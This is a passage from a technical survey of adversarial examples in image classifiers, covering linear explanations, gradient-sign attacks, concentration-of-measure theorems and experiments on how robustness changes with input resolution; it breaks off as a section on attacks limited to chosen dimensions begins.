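Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain the large responses with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of the d input numbers can change by at most ε, the worst-case perturbation changes every number by ε, following the sign of its weight, so that every term of the weighted sum pushes the output the same way. The output then changes by ε times d times the average absolute weight, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation remains ε for any d.

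A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 input values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is +1/√d or −1/√d, which is about 0.0026 in size. Changing every value by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file, moves the output by up to d × 1/√d × 1/255 = √d/255 = 1.52. If the sign of each change is random, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically the size of √d terms instead of d, or 0.0039.

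| Input dimension | Worst-case change | Typical change with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.11 | 0.0039 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.0039 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.0039 | 388 |

Whether a change of 1.52 is large depends on how much the output varies from one image to another. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the output would have the same standard deviation. The worst-case change would be six times that standard deviation for the large image and less than half that standard deviation for the small one. Pixels in photographs are correlated, so the output can vary more than this, depending on the weights.

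A large response to a small change is a mistake only if the right answer has stayed the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a linear classifier when the true rule is also linear. In that case, an adversarial example exists if the input is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This is a linear model whose output is converted to a confidence. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, but 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's error. People can still read the altered digits because nearly every pixel in the original MNIST images is either black or white. Earlier explanations of adversarial examples had suggested extreme nonlinearity and over-fitting. Neither is needed to explain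 this failure, since the model is linear before the final conversion and has only one weight per pixel.

### What random trials miss

If a tester tried a million random sign patterns on the large linear model, the largest change would probably be about 0.019, one eightieth of the worst case. The chance that a single trial reaches even a tenth of the worst case is below 10⁻³²⁶. With 784 inputs, that chance is about 1 in 400, so experience with small images is a poor guide to the large model.

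Random trials can also give the same result for models with very different worst cases. Suppose a second linear model has a weight of 1 on a single pixel value and zero on the rest. Random signs move its output by 0.0039, which is both its worst case and the typical change for the first model. The typical random response depends on the L2 size of the weights, which is 1 for both models. When the L-infinity size of the input change is limited, the worst case depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 388 for the first model and 1 for the second.

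If a tester knows that a model is linear, changing one number at a time reveals every weight after 150,529 evaluations, one for the unaltered image and one for each of its 150,528 numbers. This method fails for a nonlinear model, because the effect of changing two numbers together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Testing every combination is impossible, since there are 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ways just to choose whether each number goes up or down, and that count has 45,314 digits.

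The worst direction also differs between inputs. Two ReLU units are enough to compute |p − q|, the gap between two input numbers. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, raising p and lowering q by 0.01 increases the output from 0.20 to 0.22. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, the same change reduces it from 0.20 to 0.18. If a network adds up such gaps for 75,264 pairs of pixel values, its worst direction depends on which value is larger in each pair, so a tester has to find it again for each image.

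A developer with access to the parameters can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every number by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. This gives the exact worst case for logistic regression and an approximation for other networks. With ε = 0.25, the method made a small network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, it produced an error rate of 87.15% in another network.

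Random noise is also a poor substitute for this calculation during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on gradient-sign examples, its error rate on new examples of this kind was 17.9%. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of plus or minus ε, and 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Such noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so most noisy images are barely harder to classify than the originals.

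Someone who has both the image and the parameters can therefore often find a large response easily, but it is harder to know how far from the image the gradient remains accurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the points at which a ReLU network's response bends between an image and its altered version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and gradient-sign directions crossed many more bends than random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The evidence refutes exact linearity, but a response with many slight bends can still be nearly linear, and the number of bends does not show how much the slope changes at each.

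A failed attack does not prove that no damaging change exists. Calculating the exact distance from a given input to the nearest error is NP-hard, so the running time of all known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses random noise strong enough to cause some errors to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and every number in the image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation s. If 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary is 2.33s away, because a Gaussian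 variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time.

This distance does not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of the noise, s√d, does. For d = 150,528, a typical noise sample has an L2 size of 388s, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original input than a typical noisy copy is. Lowering the error rate in noise increases the distance to the boundary only slowly. If only one noisy copy in a million is wrong, the boundary is 4.75s away, about twice as far as before, although errors are 10,000 times rarer.

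The linear model with 150,528 weights shows the same contrast. If its output is 1 above the threshold for some image, the boundary is at an L2 distance of 1, because the weights have an L2 size of 1. Changing every pixel value by one brightness step, each in the direction that lowers the output, is enough to cross the boundary. Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of 0.43, about 110 brightness steps, to cross it 1% of the time.

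Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error by taking many small steps along the gradient. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. When they added noise with s = 0.08 to a panda picture, the network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while the noise had a length of about 31. A search that allowed any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can miss a much closer error in another.

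The largest deviation on CIFAR-10 came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts. A network adversarially trained on MNIST deviated more clearly. It became more resistant to small worst-case perturbations but no better at classifying noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as that error rate allows, and the networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, nearly all of which are about 388s from the clean image, so it does not show that the clean image is near an error.

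### The square root of d

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the average size of a weight fixed as inputs were added, which makes the worst-case response grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that weights normally shrink as the number of inputs grows. Developers usually make the variance of the random initial weights inversely proportional to the number of inputs a unit receives, to keep signals at about the same strength from one layer to the next. Typical weights are then proportional to 1/√d, so the worst-case response grows in proportion to √d, as in the table above.

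The typical weight would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the response from growing. But if a deep network started with weights that small, the signal would fade as it passed through the layers and training would fail.

Their theorem extends the result to deep ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional:

1. The rate at which a score changes with one input number is a sum over all paths from that number to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active.
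2. Wider layers have more paths, but their weights have a smaller variance in the same proportion. The two effects cancel.
3. The gradient of the score therefore has an L2 size that does not depend on d or on the network's design. Shared among d input numbers, this makes each entry about 1/√d in size.
4. A worst-case perturbation of L-infinity size ε adds up d such entries, so its effect is proportional to ε√d.

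An L2 limit gives the same growth if it rises with √d, which keeps the average change per pixel constant. If the L2 limit stays fixed as images get larger, step 3 implies no growth. The claim that sensitivity increases with input dimension is therefore incomplete without a rule for how the perturbation size changes with dimension.

The theorem applies to networks at initialization, before training. It assumes that the weights average zero and are uncorrelated, that different layers are independent, and that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, and an untrained network gives no useful answers for an attacker to change. The theorem also leaves out residual connections, which let signals skip layers and are common in modern networks. Average pooling, in which a layer averages neighbouring values, makes the gradients smaller than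 the theorem predicts.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested experimentally whether the growth survives training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The number of inputs, d, rose from 3,072 to 196,608, so √d grew eightfold, but the images contained the same information. After ordinary training, the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries still grew in proportion to √d, so the networks became easier to fool. Their accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size.

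Strong enough adversarial training stopped vulnerability from growing with image size. As the training was strengthened, the growth at first shrank with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the growth had nearly gone. Networks with the same accuracy on unaltered images were about equally vulnerable at every image size. The growth is therefore avoidable, at least when the extra pixels are copies.

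The same experiments suggest that a network's average sensitivity is fairly predictable. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways, the average size of the gradient almost determined the share of images whose class a perturbation of 0.5% of the pixel range could change. The gradients must be measured on new images, though, because as training went on, they shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between the two widened in proportion to √d. The low sensitivity on the training images is therefore over-fitting in the narrow sense. Training after the training loss reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it made the networks much more vulnerable.

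### Concentration of measure

Another group of theorems relies only on properties of the input space, regardless of how the classifier works. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can lie more than a distance ε from a set that fills at least half of it. In many high-dimensional spaces, this share is tiny even for a small ε, so almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half the space. This property is called concentration of measure.

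On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with distances measured along the surface,

α(ε) ≤ 0.63 × e^(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

If a set covers half the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions, at most 1.2% of the surface is more than ε = 0.1 away from it when d = 784. When d = 150,528, the share is at most about 10⁻³²⁷. These shares are small because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√d in size, which puts nearly all points close to the edge of any given half-sphere. Any other set of the same size has at least as many points within a distance ε as a half-sphere does.

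Even when a classifier's errors cover a much smaller share of the sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to an error. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere with d = 150,528, where α(0.0075) is just below 1%.

1. If the points within 0.0075 of an error filled less than half of the sphere, the remaining points would fill more than half. All the errors would be more than 0.0075 from that larger part, so they would make up less than 1% of the sphere, which contradicts the starting assumption.
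2. The points within 0.0075 of an error therefore fill at least half of the sphere, and all but 1% of the sphere lies within another 0.0075 of them.

So 99% of inputs are within 0.015 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. For d = 784, the same argument gives a distance of about 0.21. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes this as the common pattern, in which the classifier's errors form a set and concentration gives a minimum for how much of the data lies near it. The argument proves that a damaging change exists but does not give its direction.

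*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) considers two classes of points spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. It proves that, for any model, the error rate on a sphere sets an upper limit on the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error. For a given error rate, this distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. With d inputs and errors on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about 2.33/√d, which is 0.083 for d = 784 and 0.006 for d = 150,528.

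The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that calls every point with a length below 1.15 "inner" classifies all the points correctly, and still does so after any change smaller than 0.15, so the geometry of these data permits a robust classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs one, but reports that standard networks are extremely difficult to train to be robust on these data when d is large.

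*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, is more general. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes its result as showing that adversarial examples can be unavoidable whenever the inputs, with their distribution and a measure of distance, form a concentrated space. Later work by two of these researchers showed that an attacker can also find such examples in a reasonable time if the input numbers are independent of one another, an assumption that fits the pixels in a photograph poorly.

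Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It turns k independent Gaussian numbers, called latent variables, into an image. If its Lipschitz constant is L and the classifier assigns no class more than half of the images, the share of images whose predicted class can change within an L2 distance η is at least

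1 − 1.25 × e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, the bound is 83%. If L is 1 and the generator is scaled so that images have the same average length as the latent variables, about √k, then a change of size 2 is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. Unlike the other theorems, this one does not require the classifier to make errors, because it counts any change in the classifier's answer.

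The bound would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if people do resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural images. They also measured existing networks and found them far more sensitive than the theorem requires. For a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 images using 100 latent variables, the theorem allows a classifier to withstand perturbations of up to 10% of an average image's length before a quarter of the images can change class. Perturbations of 0.02% were enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

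### A bound for images in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, place images in a cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier assigns the class in question to at most half of the cube, and that the density of the class is never more than U times that of uniform random pixels. An image from the class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an input with a different predicted class, with a probability of at least

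1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The 2π in the printed formula's exponent looks like a slip, because the inequality it comes from gives π. A mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ per pixel value, or about two and a half brightness steps, corresponds to ε = 0.01√d. Setting U to 1, its smallest possible value, gives the following bound.

| Input dimension | ε | Guaranteed share misclassified or vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
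| 784 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | 89% |
| 150,528 | 3.88 | All but about 1.2 × 10⁻²² |

U = 1 describes pure static, where every pixel is uniform and independent, so this result doesn't prove that classifiers of large images can never resist small changes. The theorem also limits only the L2 size of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 3.88 could spread evenly over the picture or change 15 pixel values from black to white. For small L-infinity perturbations, the formula gives no useful guarantee on the cube, and Shafahi and colleagues found sets for which hardly any better guarantee is possible.

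When d is large, a small change in a class's distribution can remove the guarantee. If a class were uniform on a cube with sides of 0.9996 instead of 1, its density would be 0.9996⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10²⁶, times that of uniform pixels, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The images would hardly be safer, though. The density is uniform inside the smaller cube, so the theorem applies there with almost the same numbers if the classifier assigns at most half of that cube to the class. A class is therefore not shown to be robust just because the bound guarantees nothing.

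### Small and separated classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They start by observing that people are quite robust to small changes in images, even though the impossibility results seem to rule out such robustness.

Their first theorem is that if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under all L2 perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). An input is safe from these perturbations only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, removing an outer layer of thickness ε takes away nearly all of a region's volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 that loses a layer of thickness 0.1 keeps 0.9^d of its volume, or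 about 10⁻³⁶ for d = 784.

Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", but "localized" is clearer, because concentration of measure is a property of the space and has the opposite implication for robustness. Localization alone is a weak condition, since slightly narrower limits on every pixel shrink the volume enormously, as with the smaller cube. Two classes could also occupy the same tiny region, and then no classifier could tell them apart.

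The second theorem therefore also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region, and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε, ignoring overlaps. The theorem doesn't give a general way to find the classifier from examples.

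Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere. Class 1 consists of points within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with their distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near P, so the sphere version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee. Pal and colleagues use a flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P, but a boundary at 0.8 is more robust because concentration of measure places nearly all of class 2 close to the equator, about 1.57 from P and well away from class 1. With the boundary at 0.8 and d = 784, perturbations of 0.6 cannot move any point of class 1 across it, and they can move only about one in a million points of class 2.

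The impossibility results are consistent with the existence result because they apply when the data are spread out enough, whereas the existence result applies when the classes are localized and well separated. Researchers have to measure photographs to find out which case they resemble.

### Geometry, data or network?

In the theorems of Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al., the problem comes from the geometry of the input space, while Fawzi et al. attribute it to the geometry of the latent variables. Shafahi et al. and Pal et al. attribute it to the data, specifically how widely the classes spread and how far apart they are. Goodfellow et al. and Simon-Gabriel et al. attribute it to the network, because its weights let many small changes add up.

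Copying pixels is a good way to test these explanations, because it increases the input dimension without changing the classification problem. Shafahi and colleagues prove that it leaves the best achievable robustness the same relative to the size of the images. Suppose we replace every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of L2 size bε to at most ε, so the classifier for the large images can tolerate perturbations b times as large. The L2 norm of the images is also b times as large, so the ratio of the two is unchanged.

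Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary networks became less robust on enlarged MNIST digits, just as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network roughly doubled whenever the number of pixels per side doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The added pixels do not make the problem harder, so the extra sensitivity of ordinary networks must come from how they learn.

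How easily a network can be fooled also depends on the data. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. Both problems have ten classes, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The number of inputs cannot explain this difference. They attribute it to the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, although they could not measure the density bound U for real images.

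More inputs can help if they carry information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes and trained networks on it at several resolutions. With adversarial training, networks that used the full 256 by 256 pixels combined accuracy and robustness better than those that used lower-resolution versions.

These results suggest that the gap between the ambient dimension, d, and the intrinsic dimension, k, matters more than d alone. The ambient dimension is the number of inputs, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Copying pixels raises d but leaves k unchanged.

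A linear model shows why the gap can cause trouble. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's weights. If all the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to it. Suppose d = 150,528, k = 40, and the starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d. Almost all of the starting weight vector is then at right angles to the data, and training leaves that part unchanged even if the model ends up perfect on every input from its domain. Changing each pixel value by 1/255, in whichever direction moves the output most, would still shift the output by about 1.2. No test on unaltered inputs could reveal this, because those inputs never vary in the directions that training leaves unchanged. A penalty on large weights would reduce the problem, because it shrinks all the weights, including the part at right angles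 to the data.

The argument applies only loosely to photographs, because they do not lie in a flat space of 40 dimensions. But Fawzi and colleagues made measurements on CIFAR-10 that support the same conclusion. They first searched for perturbations that turn one generated image into another image the generator could produce, and then for perturbations of any kind. The table shows the perturbation size, as a percentage of an average image's length, that was enough to change the model's answer for a quarter of the images.

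| Network | Staying among generated images | Any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% |

An attack on the ordinary network was about 30 times easier when it could leave the set of generated images. Adversarial training increased the necessary perturbation tenfold when any direction was allowed, but by less than 50% within the set. The gap was smaller for house numbers, where attacks on one of the better networks needed perturbations of 3.1% within the set and 1.4% outside it. Generated images only imitate photographs, so some directions that seem to leave the set may be ordinary variation in real pictures.

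Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a classifier can, in principle, avoid a large gap of this kind. If it first replaces every input with the nearest image the generator can produce, its robustness to changes in any direction is at least half its robustness to changes that stay within the set of images the generator can produce. A high ambient dimension then doesn't force the gap to be large, provided that the generator is accurate and the classifier can find the nearest image.

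*From Approximation to Emergence* also argues that the geometry of spheres probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may lie close to a structured surface of lower dimension. A perturbation that moves an input off such a surface takes it outside the training domain, so a wrong answer there is a failure of extrapolation, even though the input has hardly changed. In the linear example, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.5, whereas two unrelated images with a pixel standard deviation of 0.25 are typically about 137 apart. A check based on distance to the training data would therefore not detect the perturbation.

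## Does sensitivity grow with input size in real image and audio models?

Copying pixels makes an image larger without adding detail, but a higher-resolution photograph usually has more detail as well as more pixels. A more realistic experiment therefore shrinks large photographs to several sizes and trains separate networks on each size. The results depend a good deal on how one measures the size of a change to the image. Speech recognizers are also very sensitive to worst-case changes, but there is much less evidence on whether input size is the reason.

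### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used three image collections. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the input dimension ranged from 12,288 to 480,000, about a 39-fold increase.

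They compared four architectures. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth adds a small classifier to the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with accompanying text. For each architecture they tried ordinary training, adversarial training and two defences that clean up the image first, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. This gave 64 networks per collection and 192 in total, each using images of only one size.

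For every test image that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer. They recorded its mean squared change, the average of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Their main measure, MSE90, is the mean squared change that is enough to produce a wrong answer for 90% of these images. A lower MSE90 means that the network is easier to fool. A better search might find even smaller changes, so the figures may overstate robustness.

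The table gives MSE90 for whichever of the 16 networks was the most robust at each size.

| Collection | 64 pixels a side | 400 pixels a side | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold |

At every plotted success rate besides 90%, attacks on the most robust networks also needed smaller changes on larger images. On Food-30, MSE90 fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence, by factors of between 5 and 28 overall.

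Food-30 was the only collection on which the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four sizes. On the other two, the table compares different networks across sizes, which can hide a much larger fall in a single network's MSE90. For example, the adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust network on ResynthDB at 64 pixels, but its MSE90 was about 340 times lower at 400 pixels.

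Networks that used larger images were also usually more accurate on unaltered images, so they may still classify more images correctly when the perturbation is very small.

### Average change and total distance

MSE90 is an average over all the numbers in an image, and the largest images have 39 times as many numbers as the smallest. The total L2 distance is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the input dimension. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the paper's figures for the most robust Food-30 network. A brightness step is 1/255.

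| Pixels a side | Input dimension | MSE90 | Typical change per number, in brightness steps | Total L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.22 |

As the images grew, the network became more sensitive as measured by the change needed per number, which fell by more than half, but less sensitive as measured by the total distance, which rose 2.6-fold.

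If the total distance had stayed the same, as the square-root-of-d result for untrained networks would suggest, MSE90 would have fallen 39-fold. If MSE90 had stayed the same, the total distance would have grown 6.25-fold. The Food-30 network falls between these two cases. The total distance also rose for the most robust networks on the other collections, from 2.86 to 4.55 on VegSeed and from 0.93 to 1.22 on ResynthDB.

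Some networks became more sensitive by both measures. On ResynthDB, MSE90 fell by clearly more than 39-fold for seven of the 16 combinations. For the undefended ResNet-50 it fell about 130-fold, and the total distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that input size matters more when a task relies on weak cues. That is plausible for ResynthDB, because shrinking an image may remove the faint traces that distinguish one generator from another. At 400 pixels a network can use those traces, but a tiny change may also alter them.

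The best measure depends on the purpose. Electronic noise in a camera affects every pixel value, so its total L2 size grows with the number of pixels, and the mean squared change is the fairer measure. The mean squared change is also a better guide to visibility, though an imperfect one. If two images fill the same area of a screen, the eye blends neighbouring pixels more in the image with more pixels, so the same mean squared change would probably be harder to see there.

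Total distance is more useful for mathematical guarantees, which are often given as an L2 distance within which the answer cannot change. A guaranteed distance of 1 covers an average change of 2.3 brightness steps per number in an image 64 pixels on a side, but only 0.4 in one 400 pixels on a side. If two networks take images of different sizes, the same guarantee can therefore cover very different amounts of ordinary image noise.

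### Do more pixels force MSE90 to fall?

A network for large images could avoid the fall in MSE90 by discarding the extra detail. It could average each 4 by 4 block of a 256-pixel image and pass the result to the 64-pixel Food-30 network. By the same argument as for copied pixels, fooling the combined system would take a total distance of about 4 × 1.97 = 7.9. The most robust network trained directly on 256-pixel images could be fooled at a distance of only 4.12.

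This calculation assumes that the averaged images closely resemble the shrunken ones used to train the small network. The combined system would also be only as accurate as the small network on unaltered images. But the calculation shows that MSE90 need not fall as the number of pixels grows. Some of the extra sensitivity seems to come from using fine detail to classify images more accurately.

The CLIP-based networks complicate the comparison in another way. They resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. A change in the encoder's input dimension therefore cannot explain why the undefended version's MSE90 on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold as the original image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels.

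Resizing limits which changes can reach the encoder. A 64-pixel image has only 12,288 values, so changes made before it is enlarged can span only about 8% of the dimensions of the encoder's input. Enlarged images also have less detail than those that started at 400 pixels. Either difference could explain the fall for these networks.

### Image classes fill a tiny part of the space

The concentration theorems show that small damaging changes must exist if a class is spread widely enough through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are spread that widely. For each class, they found a box that contains all its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which those images vary most. They then calculated

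λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

The volume is therefore e^(−λd), and a typical side of the box is e^(−λ) long. If λ is 0.8, a typical side is 0.45 long, compared with 1 for a side of the cube of possible images.

| Collection | Average class, 32 pixels a side | Average class, 96 pixels a side | All classes together, 32 pixels | All classes together, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
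| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

These values are far too high for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to be useful. With so many dimensions, its guarantee is non-trivial only if π times the mean squared change is at least about λ. If λ is 0.8, the mean squared change must be at least about 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. The changes that fooled the networks were at least hundreds of times smaller.

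The measured values of λ are probably too high, especially for the larger images. Calculating the volume required more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, so a new photograph might well fall outside the box. At 96 pixels a side there are 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images, so some directions are poorly sampled and the measured box is too narrow along them. But even a large error would not make the guarantee hold, because the values would have to be thousands of times smaller.

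The table also shows that all the classes together occupy a tiny part of the space. Much of the shrinkage must therefore come from something the images have in common, such as neighbouring pixels with similar values, rather than from differences between classes. Robust classification also requires well-separated classes, and the researchers consider this generally intractable to check for real images. Their measurements rule out one proof that classifiers of these images must be easy to fool, but they do not prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists. They also do not show whether the trend is due to the geometry of the space, the data or the design of the networks.

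### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

Making a network choose a particular wrong class takes a larger change than making it choose any wrong class. The table gives the ratio of the two mean squared changes, averaged over target classes, for the most robust network at each size.

| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
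| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

For the hardest target class, the ratio was between about 3 and 6.5, so the extra change needed is modest. On VegSeed and Food-30, the ratio was smaller for the largest images than for the smallest. On ResynthDB it was larger, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical fluctuations, because the changes at 400 pixels are so small. A different network was also the most robust at that size.

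They prove that if a classifier assigns at least a share V₀ of the cube of possible images to every class, reaching a chosen class takes at most an additional L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), whatever the input dimension d. For 30 classes with equal shares, this bound is 1.04. If the perturbation limit grows with √d, the additional distance becomes negligible relative to that limit as d increases.

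The Food-30 results do not follow this pattern when converted to total distance, because the additional distance rose from about 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400 instead of staying fixed. The theorem also requires the classes to be spread widely through the cube, and the same paper found that real images are not. The theorem therefore does not explain the result, though it can still motivate the experiment.

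### Very small images and over-fitting

Sensitivity does not always rise steadily with image size. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and trained similar networks at each size. They measured robustness by how many correctly classified images were still classified correctly after an attack. As the images grew, robustness first rose and then fell, except under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where it showed no initial rise.

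Sun and colleagues suspect that networks trained on very small images over-fit. Their evidence is that accuracy on unaltered test images was also lower at those sizes. But shrinking an image also removes detail a network needs, which would lower test accuracy even without over-fitting. Comparing training and test accuracy at each size would help separate the two explanations. The results do not conflict with the Food-30 trend, since the smallest images in that experiment were already larger than the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

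The same paper varied the amount of training data, using artificially generated images for the largest training sets. More data improved test accuracy, as usual, but at first made the networks easier to fool. Robustness improved only with much larger training sets, by which point the networks were so confident that their gradients almost vanished. Sun and colleagues interpret this as real robustness, but very small gradients can also make an attack fail even though input changes that would fool the network still exist.

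### Changing only some of the numbers

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the image size and the network fixed, and let an attack change only certain pixel values or move the image only along certain directions, which they picked at random for each image. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

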